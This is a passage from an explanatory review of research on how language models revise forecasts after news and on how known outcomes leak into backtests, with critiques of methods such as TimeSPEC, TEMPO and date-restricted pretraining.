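| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26% | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 34% | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 0.027 | 0.024 |

The DeepSeek-R1 models are versions of the others with extra training in reasoning, which seems to have helped at the two larger sizes. Every model was further from the crowd after the news than before it (last column). Errors on the relative measure of size ranged from 0.094 to 0.107.

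Yuan and colleagues conclude that models often move in the right direction but far too little. The table does not support the claim about direction, because picking one of the three labels at random would match the crowd a third of the time, and no model did much better. The evidence for that claim comes from a second experiment, which asked models directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. The 7B and 8B reasoning models then matched the crowd 47% and 49% of the time. But both strongly favored "still" (no change), and a model that always gave that answer would match the crowd whenever the crowd's forecast had not moved.

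### Is the response really too small?

The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10. A model that uses whole numbers cannot match a crowd forecast that moves from 60% to 65%, because it can only keep its answer or change it by about ten points. The researchers counted even the smallest movement in the crowd's forecast as a shift, so keeping the same answer counted as a miss. This probably explains part of the gap between the two experiments.

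The squared error also has no sign. If the crowd moves up 10 points, a model that moves up 25 and one that moves down 5 have the same error. A better measure of under-response would be the slope

β = Σ Δp·Δh / Σ Δh²,

which is below 1 when models move too little in the crowd's direction and above 1 when they move too much.

A further difficulty is that the researchers converted the crowd's probability P before the comparison, using

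h = σ(log₂(P/0.5)),

where σ again keeps the result between 0 and 1. At P = 100%, h is only 0.73. A crowd that moves from 50% to 90% shifts by 0.20 on this scale, so a model that copied it exactly would seem to move twice as far as it should. The conversion would hide under-response in such cases, not create it, but it makes the errors hard to interpret.

The choice of news has the opposite effect. The crowd's shift covers everything that happened between the opening of the question and the date of the news, which could be months. The model sees only the title and headline of one item. If that item accounts for a quarter of the crowd's movement, a model that weighs it perfectly will still seem to respond too little. But when the researchers supplied all the matched items in order in a further experiment, the two larger models matched the crowd's direction slightly less often (32% and 30%),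 so missing items are not the whole explanation.

The news articles are also only loosely matched to changes in the crowd's forecast. The researchers treated each new Metaculus comment of at least 20 characters as a sign of possible news, searched for articles from the week before, and kept the one most similar to the comment. But a commenter may be discussing an old argument, or an article that changed nobody's forecast. The crowd is also an imperfect standard, since many of its members are slow to return and update their forecasts.

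The models EvolveCast tested have between 1.5 and 8 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial systems, so the results provide almost no evidence about current frontier models. They are good evidence that small models update poorly, but weak evidence that small models systematically update too little.

### The opposite claim

Lu reports from preliminary tests that models "tend to update more when they read opposing news articles", in contrast to expert forecasters, who update in small steps. Lu gives no figures for this.

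The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a model moves its forecast about ten points after any article that points clearly in one direction. It would underreact to a court ruling that justifies a move of 30 points and overreact to an opinion column that justifies two. A study of all news could then find too little movement on average, while someone who showed the model a few opposing articles would see too much. EvolveCast contains both patterns, because the smallest reasoning model often predicted a rise when the crowd's forecast had fallen or stayed the same.

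Atanasov and colleagues resized the steps in human forecasters' forecast histories. Doing the same with a model's forecast history would show whether its revisions are too large or too small, without relying on the crowd.

### News, market prices and extreme probabilities

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a crowd forecast. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, tested 23 models on 1,367 events from the US market Kalshi, about three quarters of them in sports. Their benchmark, Prophet Arena, gives every model the same news sources and the latest market prices, so differences between models do not come from better searching.

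On a subset of 100 events, the researchers removed the news, the prices or both. Forecasts were best with both and worst with neither. They were nearly as good with prices alone as with both, although adding news made their quality more consistent. News helped more in politics than in sports or entertainment, and it sometimes made forecasts worse.

Models also avoided extreme probabilities. Among contracts that paid out, most models gave lower probabilities than the market did, especially when the market was nearly certain. Llama 4 Scout's forecasts were the most cautious, while GPT-5's and Grok 4's were closer to the market's. However, this comparison excludes events where a confident market was wrong and a cautious forecast scored better. Across all events, GPT-5 and the market had practically equal Brier scores (0.184 and 0.187), and GPT-5's probabilities matched actual frequencies better.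 Caution also does little harm in any one case. If the true chance is 98%, a forecast of 88% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.01.

Several models were more accurate than the market long before an event was settled, but the market overtook them in the final hours. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the market's faster use of breaking news. But the prompt included the latest market prices, so a model could have roughly matched the market by repeating them. The models apparently gave too little weight to these prices in the final hours, even though they were the best evidence available to them.

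Language models are not always reluctant to give extreme probabilities. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had to search for evidence themselves on 126 questions from another market, Polymarket. GPT-5.5 was more than 80% confident in 34% of its forecasts, but only 79% of those were right. The market was that confident in 45% of cases and was right in 95% of those. Including an established market price in the prompt may keep a model from being too confident in its own research.

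### A belief in writing

Murphy's system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, makes a model keep a written record of its current belief. The record contains a probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence for and against, and the open questions. At each of up to ten steps, the model revises the record and chooses its next action, such as a search.

One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, after President Trump had ordered the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico. In one run, the model moved as follows:

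| Step | Probability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | No information |
| 1 | 5% | Attempts to rename places usually fail |
| 2 | 65% | Trump's order, and a changed label on Google Maps |
| 3–9 | 65% | Searches without a clear result |
| 10 | 28% | WorldAtlas uses fixed map images, which take years to update |

The site did not change the name in time. The last drop in the forecast came when the model had to commit to an answer. Until then, it had given no weight to the signs it had already found that the maps were fixed images. The other four runs missed this point, and the average forecast across all five was 57%.

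Murphy tested the written belief by running the same search system with and without it on 400 past questions. The results use the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which a constant forecast of 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. The belief raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's index by 3.0 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 2.0. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation between runs on market questions also fell from 9.4 to 3.0 points, so steadier forecasts may account for much of the benefit. GPT-5.4's index fell by 0.4 points, which could be chance, and Murphy could not determine why that model did not benefit.

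A short written belief may be able to replace the full record of a search. In a smaller comparison, Murphy kept only the question, the latest belief and the latest result at each step. The index was 2.4 points higher than with the full history, though the 95% confidence interval (−0.2 to 4.4) just includes zero.

### Would Bayes' rule do better?

Despite the system's name, the model simply writes down a new probability at each step. Murphy compared this with an explicit calculation. For each search result, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the text would be if the answer were yes (r₁) and if it were no (r₀). The weight of the evidence is

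λ = log((r₁ + 0.5)/(r₀ + 0.5)),

and the final forecast b follows from the starting forecast b₀ by

log-odds(b) = log-odds(b₀) + α·Σλ.

For example, ratings of 8 and 3 make the text about 2.4 times as likely if the answer is yes. The factor α reduces the total because search results overlap. Suppose five articles report the same poll, and the poll is twice as likely if the answer is yes. Counting the poll once moves a forecast from 50% to 67%. Treating the articles as independent evidence multiplies the odds by 2⁵ = 32 and moves the forecast to 97%. With α = 0.35, the five articles move it to 77%.

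| Method | Brier score on 80 questions |
|---|---|
| Starting forecast, never revised | 0.136 |
| Best version of the explicit calculation | 0.117 |
| Model writes its own probability | 0.088 |

The explicit calculation did worse even though Murphy chose α on the same 80 questions, which gave the calculation an advantage. Its best version used short summaries of the search results and took earlier evidence into account. When the ratings ignored earlier evidence and used the raw text, the best α was 0.05, which meant disregarding nearly all of the calculation's output. The problem lies more with the ratings than with Bayes' rule, because the rule's results are only as good as the likelihoods that go into it. A model that writes its own probability can account for five articles sharing one source without anyone specifying how much to discount them.

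All these findings come from past questions. Murphy filtered the search results by date, but a second check still found later information in about 1.5% of them.

### Revising during a single research session

DeepForecaster, a system by Chai and colleagues, also keeps a written belief, but the model decides when to update it. After finishing a line of research, the model records its probabilities, conclusions, evidence and remaining questions. The system then deletes the raw search results, and the model continues from the record.

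The researchers trained a 35-billion-weight Qwen model to work this way. Another model, which didn't know the outcome, graded each stretch of research, partly on whether Qwen changed its probabilities in proportion to the evidence. Qwen could earn full marks for keeping its old forecast if it had found nothing relevant. The two versions are named after their training algorithms, PPO and GRPO.

On 229 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of events still undecided when the models answer, the PPO version's average Brier score improved from 0.200 at its first recorded belief to 0.160 at its last. It also improved on two other sets of questions, with little change over the last quarter of the research. The GRPO version improved on those two sets too, but on ForecastBench more research made it more confident without making it more accurate. Its average confidence rose from 70% to 75%, while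 its Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.176 to 0.183.

In two cases, the revisions moved the forecast toward the correct answer. The PPO version gave a 98% chance that Airbnb's share price would reach $188 in a given week, after finding a high of $189.33. It then lowered its forecast to 58%, 47% and 45%, because only prices after the market's creation counted and the high might have come before that. The answer was no. The GRPO version gave a 4% chance that a character would say "leprechaun" in a television episode, because the word is rare. It raised its forecast to 94% after finding that a central character is half leprechaun, and the answer was yes.

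In both cases the model also found and used the market's price, so some of the improvement may come from copying that price. The fall from 0.200 to 0.160 also doesn't measure how much the written belief helped, since any search should improve a forecast. The best evidence for the method comes from the Polymarket questions, where it lowered the untrained model's score from 0.221 to 0.193.

### Revising over weeks

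The world hardly changes during a research session. Information about the Airbnb rule and the half-leprechaun character was available from the start, and the model changed its forecast because it had only just read it, so steps of 40 or 90 points can be reasonable. Revising a forecast over weeks also requires the forecaster to return to the question without being asked, distinguish new developments from old ones, and account for the time that has passed.

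*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the news from 24 December 2025 to 28 March 2026 one day at a time. Agents had 330 questions to forecast and a searchable archive that grew by about 244,000 articles during the replay. Each day they could search, revise any forecast, or move on to the next day. They had to propose the possible answers themselves and give each a probability.

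Some agents had to be told to update their forecasts. In early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models made forecasts on the first day and then kept advancing the calendar without revising them. After the researchers changed the instructions to encourage revision, DeepSeek V4 Pro revised almost every forecast and improved substantially, while GLM 5.1 made the fewest updates and did poorly.

GPT-5.5 was the most accurate agent. The researchers ran it under three conditions:

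| Condition | Most likely answer correct |
|---|---|
| Daily replay, but no new articles | 17.9% |
| Daily replay with new articles | 24.8% |
| Fresh forecast one day before each outcome | 31.2% |

The news clearly helped. But the agent that followed events for weeks did worse than the same model starting from nothing on the last day, and gained only about half of what the new articles could have given it:

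(24.8 − 17.9)/(31.2 − 17.9) ≈ 52%.

Part of the shortfall is probably due to attention, because the fresh forecasts came from a separate prompt for each question, while the daily agent had to manage hundreds at once. Another experiment suggests that anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting number, also contributes. The researchers started every agent with the first forecasts of the weakest one, Qwen3.6 Plus. On their scale, 1 is perfect, 0 is the score for making no forecast, and −1 means full confidence in a wrong answer. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all improved, but none reached 0 by the end, even though they could see that the forecasts were scoring below it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had finished above 0 when they started from their own forecasts.

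Notes also helped, so deleting the old forecasts is not a complete solution. In a further test, all three models did worse when they could not store notes. When a search returned only weak or outdated articles, an agent with notes often kept a sensible earlier estimate, while one without them reasoned from scratch and changed its forecast too much. But agents sometimes treated their old notes as established facts and made overconfident mistakes. The same memory that keeps an agent from overreacting to weak news can therefore make it react too little to strong news.

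Goel and colleagues could compare the agents with Polymarket on a few questions. GPT-5.5's forecasts for Nepal's next prime minister moved with the market but slightly behind it, partly because the archive had no social media posts. GPT-5.5 was ahead of the market on the Super Bowl and much worse than it on the Grammy awards. These are individual examples, so they do not show whether models are generally slower than the crowd.

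What an agent stores may matter as much as whether it stores anything. In *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2026) had models answer the same open questions each day, from four days to one day before the outcome. Their system, Milkyway, compares a model's successive attempts and stores short pieces of advice about what to track, which sources to check and when to stay uncertain. It does not carry over the old forecast or the evidence. The table shows how many points, on a scale of 0 to 100, the models gained between their first and last attempts.

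| Model and date | Questions | Nothing stored | Free-form notes | Structured advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, 5 May | 35 | 0.9 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.4, 6 May | 28 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 6 May | 28 | 3.7 | not tested | 13.0 |
| GLM-5.1, 6 May | 28 | 4.5 | not tested | 15.5 |

Structured advice gave the largest gain in every row, but the samples are small, and three of the four rows come from the same day. The researchers' own example is also unclear. The question asked for a migration figure for the Chinese province of Hebei, and the true value was 4.48. With structured advice, the model's forecasts were 35.20, 5.46, 5.23 and 5.24. Without it, the last forecast was about 27, because the model was reading the wrong statistic. But by the researchers' account, stored advice could not affect a forecast until the third attempt, and the large correction came at the second, so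 the advice can at most have kept the model from going back to the wrong statistic.

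## How do known outcomes leak into tests on past events?

Many of the forecasting experiments described so far used questions that were already settled when the model answered. Researchers call such a test a backtest. The model must forecast as if it were an earlier date, called the as-of date, and may use nothing published later. A live test instead uses questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet. A live test of one-year forecasts takes a year, while a backtest can score hundreds of forecasts the same day.

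In tests on past events, the answers already exist and can reach the model. This temporal leakage makes the model look better at forecasting than it is. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes three main routes: the training data, the search results, and the choice and wording of the questions.

### Outcomes in the training data

A model that has learned who won an election can recall the winner instead of predicting one. Using only questions settled after the model's cutoff may not prevent this. Developers publish cutoffs to warn users that the model is unreliable about later events, and do not guarantee that the training data contains nothing from after that date.

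OpenAI gives GPT-4o a cutoff of October 2023. Asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When its system prompt gave the cutoff as November 2023, it answered correctly with 15 November, although the announcement came on 8 November, after the official cutoff. The model may have guessed, because in October newspapers were already discussing a visit.

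In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how much knowing outcomes can improve a model's score. They gave two models the same Metaculus questions, all settled in the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1, with a cutoff of September 2024, had a Brier score of 0.204, while DeepSeek-V3.2, with a cutoff around the end of 2024, had a better score of 0.136. DeepSeek did slightly worse on questions later than both cutoffs (0.23 against 0.21), so its earlier lead was not simply due to better forecasting. Some of that lead may still have come from fresher background knowledge, which is a legitimate advantage.

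### Old pages with new contents

Search can bring in later information even when the model's weights contain none. Google and DuckDuckGo let users limit results to pages from before a certain date, and many backtests rely on this filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested it on about 390 Metaculus questions in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, with the filter set to the day each question opened. They collected roughly 100 pages per question and had a language model grade how much each page revealed about the outcome.

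About a third of the pages contained later information. On Google, 71% of the questions had at least one page that gave strong evidence of the outcome, and 41% had at least one that stated it. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

The later information got through in several ways:

- The owners of a missile database from 2017 had kept adding launches up to 2023.
- An article from 2016 had a box of related stories, one of which reported a North Korean missile launch in December 2023. The question was whether there would be such a launch.
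- A page that gave its last update as 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.
- A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, so a model could infer that none had broken out by 2024.

Leakage was more common for older as-of dates, because pages had had longer to change. On Google, 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025.

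El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer. Its Brier score was 0.244 without search, 0.242 with only clean pages, and 0.108 with only pages that gave the answer or strong evidence for it. In an ordinary backtest, the model would see a few leaky pages among dozens of clean ones, so leakage would probably improve the score less. But because clean pages barely helped, nearly all of the apparent benefit of searching would still come from leakage.

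An unchanged page can leak the outcome too, because today's search engine ranks the old pages. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic.

Removing every page that contains later information creates a subtler bias. Suppose an article predicted the wrong outcome and its publisher later added a correction. The article would have misled the forecaster at the as-of date, but the filter removes it because of the correction, so the forecaster appears more accurate than it would have been. A frozen archive of pages saved before the outcome avoids this problem, but it includes only the pages that someone saved in time.

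### Questions that give themselves away

Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher uses the question in a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026. A model that knows it is 2025 and that the question has been settled can conclude that the answer is no, without knowing anything about her health.

*Pitfalls* found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published collection, and at least 10% in another, allowed this kind of deduction. If a model has an average Brier score of 0.20 on 90% of the questions and scores perfectly on the other 10% by deducing the answers, its overall average improves to 0.18. The paper did not show that models use such hints. The remedy is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the day of the test.

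Questions written afterwards from news reports can give away the answer in a different way, because newspapers mostly report what happened. One question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this beforehand, so the detail suggests the answer is yes. On one collection of such yes-or-no questions, even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time.

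Comparisons with human forecasters can mislead even if the outcome does not leak. For example, people began betting in May 2023 on whether an AI system would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that has learned the bettors' estimate can repeat it and appear to forecast as well as they do.

### Telling a model to forget

The easiest defense is to instruct the model to answer as if its knowledge ended on the as-of date. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* For facts and causes, they counted the instruction as successful if it made the model switch to the earlier answer. For word meanings, it only had to move the model's definition closer to the old one.

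| What the model has to ignore | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A newer fact that the question asks for | With a cutoff in 2022, the US president is Joe Biden, not Donald Trump | 82.5% |
| A newer meaning of a word | With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" is the sound of a clock | 70.0% |
| A later event that influenced the answer | With a cutoff in 2018, the Tokyo Olympics will be in 2020, not 2021 | 19.2% |

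In the Olympics example, the model has to ignore the pandemic even though the question does not mention it. Forecasting questions are often like this, because later events affect the outcome without appearing in the question. Two reasoning models did much better on this kind of question, with DeepSeek-R1 succeeding about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 51%.

*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) improved the instruction by having the model write two short sentences before answering, one restating its cutoff and one recalling relevant facts, with their years, from before that date. With both sentences, GPT-4o's share of correct answers on the causal questions rose from 51% to 66%, Llama 3.3 70B's from 39% to 59%, and gpt-oss-120b's from 62% to 70%. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step lowered its share to 25%, perhaps because it then wrote out the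 later facts it was supposed to ignore.

These rates depend heavily on how researchers select the questions. With the plain instruction and the original measure of success, GPT-4o reached 57% in this study but only 14% in the earlier one, where Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff.

They also asked Llama 3.3 whether 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before each event. The two sentences raised its success rate from 72% to 90%. However, the correct answer was always no, so a model that had just become more likely to say no would also have improved.

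Forecasting is the more relevant test. Li and colleagues told nine models to use only knowledge from before January 2023, then compared their performance on 201 questions settled before every model's cutoff and 276 settled after every cutoff. The models should have done equally well on both sets if the instruction worked, but it closed only 48% of the gap. It closed the most on business questions (91%) and the least on politics (33%), perhaps because models learn heavily reported events more thoroughly. The remaining difference in Brier score averaged 0.086 for reasoning models and 0.064 for the others.

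The models' written reasoning gave little sign of this leakage. When told to reason before answering, the reasoning models avoided mentioning later events in 98.8% of their explanations. Similarly, the as-of date changed the labels on GPT-5's answers about economic figures but barely changed their accuracy.

Some of the remaining gap may be due to how far ahead the events were rather than to leakage. A model with no information from after January 2023 would have to forecast at most about 15 months ahead on the older questions, but at least two years ahead on the newer ones. Metaculus users found the two sets about equally difficult (0.232 and 0.243), but they had current news for both.

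Telling a model to ignore outcomes it already knows is easy, but it is hard to measure how much the instruction harms the model's forecasting. If the instruction works, scores on past questions should fall, because some of the accuracy came from knowing the answers.

### Checking the date of every claim

Another approach is to check the model's reasons before accepting its forecast. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, February 2026) introduces a system called TimeSPEC that does this. The model searches with a date filter and drafts a forecast with reasons. A supervising step splits the reasons into single claims and looks up when each became public. If any are too recent, the model searches again and writes a new draft, which gets the same check. The final forecast may use only the question and the claims that passed.

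The researchers measure leakage by how much the late claims influence the forecast. For each claim i, φᵢ is the change in the forecast's score from adding that claim, averaged over different selections of the other claims. With ℓᵢ = 1 for a claim that became public too late and 0 for any other, leakage is

Σ|φᵢ|ℓᵢ / Σ|φᵢ|.

If a forecast depends on three claims with influences of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the strongest is too recent, leakage is 60%.

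They tested search and supervision separately and together on 1,942 questions settled before the models' cutoffs. Each cell shows leakage, then the Brier score.

| Search | Supervision | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5.2%, 0.195 | 2.7%, 0.132 | 1.0%, 0.161 |
| No | Yes | 1.6%, 0.201 | 1.7%, 0.132 | 0.8%, 0.160 |
| Yes | No | 13.1%, 0.146 | 8.9%, 0.122 | 4.7%, 0.158 |
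| Yes | Yes (TimeSPEC) | 1.8%, 0.161 | 1.0%, 0.126 | 0.8%, 0.161 |

All four setups included an instruction to respect the as-of date. Adding search alone made every model more accurate but multiplied leakage by 2.5 to 4.7. Supervising the search removed 83% to 89% of that leakage and worsened the Brier score by 0.003 to 0.015. On 827 other questions, settled after the models' cutoffs, search alone still produced 17% to 19% leakage, which must have come from the pages the search returned. TimeSPEC reduced it to 3% to 4%.

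The loss of accuracy depends on how much anyone could have known at the as-of date. The next table shows Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy on three tasks, each on its own scale from 0 to 1, with leakage in brackets. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on the stock task.

| Task | Instruction only | Search added | TimeSPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank five stocks by return, December 2019 to June 2020 | 0.704 (26%) | 0.724 (73%) | 0.613 (12%) |
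| Estimate a basketball player's next salary | 0.635 (59%) | 0.889 (62%) | 0.695 (13%) |
| Predict a US Supreme Court decision | 0.815 (12%) | 0.835 (33%) | 0.818 (6%) |

Checking the claims reduced accuracy only slightly for court decisions, because these depend largely on precedents that were available beforehand. Accuracy fell by 0.09 compared with the instruction alone for share prices, where nobody in December 2019 could have foreseen the pandemic's effect.

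TimeSPEC's main weakness is that the same model writes the final forecast, with its weights unchanged. A remembered outcome can influence the probability it chooses even if every claim it sees is old enough to use, and the leakage measure can miss this because it covers only written reasons. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system blocks later knowledge without removing it. TimeSPEC also needs several rounds of searching and checking for every question.

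### Training a model to respect the as-of date

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, tried to build this restraint into the model itself. They argue that erasing knowledge would not work, because a fact from March 2020 is legitimate evidence when the as-of date is in June 2020 but a leak when it is in January 2020. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

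For every training question, the model writes a group of answers, each with a list of dated evidence. If any answer in the group contains a claim from after the as-of date, the whole group is scored on leakage alone, and an answer with n late claims earns

e^(−0.5n).

One late claim lowers the reward from 1 to 0.61, and two lower it to 0.37. The model can earn rewards for accuracy only when no answer in the group contains a late claim. If each answer has a 10% chance of leaking, a group of eight has no leaks 43% of the time (0.9⁸), so training mainly reduces leakage until it becomes rare.

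Each cell in the next table gives accuracy, with the share of late claims in brackets. That share is a simple count, so it is not comparable with the TimeSPEC percentages above. The last column shows the untrained model's accuracy on separate questions settled after its cutoff, whose outcomes it cannot have learned.

| Model and task | Instruction only | After TEMPO | Untrained, outcomes unknown |
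|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, stocks | 0.584 (5.4%) | 0.625 (2.5%) | 0.476 |
| Qwen3-30B, salaries | 0.607 (8.1%) | 0.658 (3.7%) | 0.454 |
| Qwen3-30B, court cases | 0.757 (2.2%) | 0.804 (0.7%) | 0.707 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, stocks | 0.690 (12.7%) | 0.630 (2.4%) | 0.497 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, salaries | 0.558 (11.9%) | 0.631 (1.7%) | 0.549 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, court cases | 0.675 (2.1%) | 0.741 (0.6%) | 0.647 |

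TEMPO made late claims rarer in all six comparisons and reduced accuracy in only one. TimeSPEC left fewer late claims than TEMPO in five of the six, but TEMPO needs no searching or checking after training. That training takes about six hours for each model and task, requires access to the weights, and relies on another language model to check the dates.

Zhang and Stadie conclude from the last column that the trained models really predict from earlier evidence, because they do better than models that cannot know the outcome. But training may also teach a model to find old evidence for an answer it remembers, because the reward can detect a late claim only if the model writes it down. Both untrained models ranked stocks no better than chance when the outcomes were unknown. After TEMPO, they scored about 0.63 on the pandemic months, whose outcomes they could have learned in pretraining.

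The stock questions used for training came from July 2020 to June 2024, after the test period, so training rewarded the model for getting later returns right. Different market conditions or better reasoning could also explain the higher scores. Running the trained models on the questions with unknown outcomes would help decide between these explanations, but the published comparison used only the untrained models.

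### Training only on earlier text

The surest defense is to train a new model from scratch on text from before the as-of date, so it has no later knowledge to suppress. Finance researchers do this to test trading strategies. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each on about 100 billion tokens. Each model has 1.3 billion weights and took about 2,000 hours on an A100 chip to train.

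The models rated 61,290 news headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. When each headline was rated by a model from the previous year, a rating one standard deviation better was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated the headlines from every year, the figure was 0.330 percentage points. The difference suggests that about a seventh of the 2024 model's apparent effect came from knowledge of later events.

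The DatedGPT models did about as well on general tests as other open models of their size, so the date limit seems to reduce performance little when recent web text is plentiful. The greater limitation is that researchers can rarely afford to train a big model for every date. On MMLU, a four-option test of academic knowledge, DatedGPT scored 23% to 24%, no better than guessing.

Other finance researchers also accept some loss of ability. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) states that limiting training text by date necessarily makes models weaker than contemporary ones. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), Malamud, Kelly and colleagues narrowed the gap with models of up to 4 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training text. The paper reports that investment portfolios built with these models performed nearly as well as those built with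 models trained on later text.

There is less historical text than modern text to train on, and much of it comes from error-prone scans. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion weights on text from before 1931 and a second model of the same design on modern web text. The model trained on the older text did worse on average, but removing questions that would not have made sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

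*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference. The paper's model, TypewriterLM, scored 36% on HellaSwag, a four-option test of everyday reasoning, while a smaller modern Qwen model scored 66%. Part of the gap comes from the test's modern language. When the researchers moved the questions into an older setting and style, TypewriterLM scored 40% and Qwen 54%.

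A model trained on period text can still have an advantage on text from its own era. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on English texts from 1831 to 1930. Talkie was the best of the open models at giving authentic answers a higher probability than false or anachronistic ones, ahead of a modern model more than five times its size. But when the models had to write their own answers, those trained only on historical text could not compete with commercial ones.

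Even these models have some leakage. An earlier version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the current one contains information about the United Nations. TypewriterLM contains some information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act because library catalogs often date a journal by its first issue, so later volumes of old journals passed the filter.

Luo and colleagues also asked the models to explain historical events. On the more lenient scoring, talkie could explain 53.3% of events from before its cutoff and 0.9% of later ones, while TypewriterLM could explain 20.3% and 0.6%. TypewriterLM explained fewer later events, but it also explained far fewer of the earlier events it was supposed to learn about. As a share of its score on earlier events, its leakage is nearly twice talkie's (3.0% against 1.7%).

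Post-training can reintroduce modern knowledge because developers usually use a current model to write or grade the example answers. Yan et al. and Luo et al. therefore allowed only answers made up of words from a dated source document and a short list of common function words.

### Less leakage, older knowledge

The most reliable ways of removing leakage make a model's knowledge older. Yan and colleagues tested each year's events with a model from the previous year, so its knowledge was at least six months old on average. It was probably older than that, because they dated web pages by when a crawler collected them, and crawls contain many old pages. These pages cannot leak later events, but the model can still learn outdated facts from them.

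Cautious tests of ordinary models have the same effect. Because stated cutoffs are unreliable, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* suggests leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff, or using only questions settled after the model's release. Claude Fable 5.2 was released about four months after its cutoff, and about 8% of the office-holders in the earlier example would have left in that time.

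The same paper suggests restricting searches to Wikipedia and reliably dated news, or ranking pages with older or simpler search methods. Both reduce leakage but also make it harder for the model to find evidence that was current at the as-of date. A model that is wrong about who the finance minister is can reason well and still make a poor forecast, so a low score on a leak-free test doesn't by itself show that the model is bad at forecasting.

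## How can a test separate skill from leakage and from stale knowledge?

A model seems better at forecasting past events than it is when it remembers the outcomes, and outdated knowledge makes it seem worse. Both errors can affect the same score, so a tester has to measure each separately to find out how well the model reasons about the future.

Testers usually check whether a model remembers outcomes by comparing its scores on questions settled before and after its knowledge cutoff. They suspect leakage if the model does much better on the earlier questions. Zhang and Stadie (2026) found in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check can raise false alarms.

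### Models that could not have remembered the answers

They tested five leading models on settled questions from the live test ForecastBench. For each model, they kept only questions settled at least 30 days after its stated cutoff, so its training data should not have contained the outcomes. They then split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. To allow for differences in difficulty, they measured how much smaller the model's squared error was than the crowd's.

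Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. The usual check would have labeled all four as contaminated. The fifth, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff and therefore the shortest period of questions, and its gap was 0.017. When the researchers compared all five models on questions from that period, March to July 2026, every gap was 0.017 or less and none was significant. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008.

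Zhang and Stadie attribute the original gaps to the recency advantage. A model knows more about the situation shortly after its cutoff than about the situation a year later, so its forecasts get worse over time even without leakage. However, *FOReCAst* (2025), a benchmark that tested older models, found no clear decline in forecasting performance for questions further from the cutoff. The mix of questions may also have changed over the longer periods.

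The researchers see the results from the common period as evidence that the stated cutoffs are accurate, because a model that had learned later outcomes should have kept its gap there. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.5. Its stated cutoff is December 2025, so it could have learned some outcomes from January and February without showing a gap on questions from March onward.

### Three ingredients in one score

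A score on past events reflects the model's skill, its recency advantage and any leakage. After the cutoff there is no leakage. Before the cutoff, the tester sees only

observed error = honest error − reduction from leakage,

where the honest error is what the model would have scored with legitimate knowledge alone. Suppose a model's average Brier score is 0.15 before its cutoff and 0.20 after it. All of these explanations fit:

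| Honest error before the cutoff | Legitimate advantage on earlier questions | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | −0.05 (earlier questions were harder) | 0.10 |

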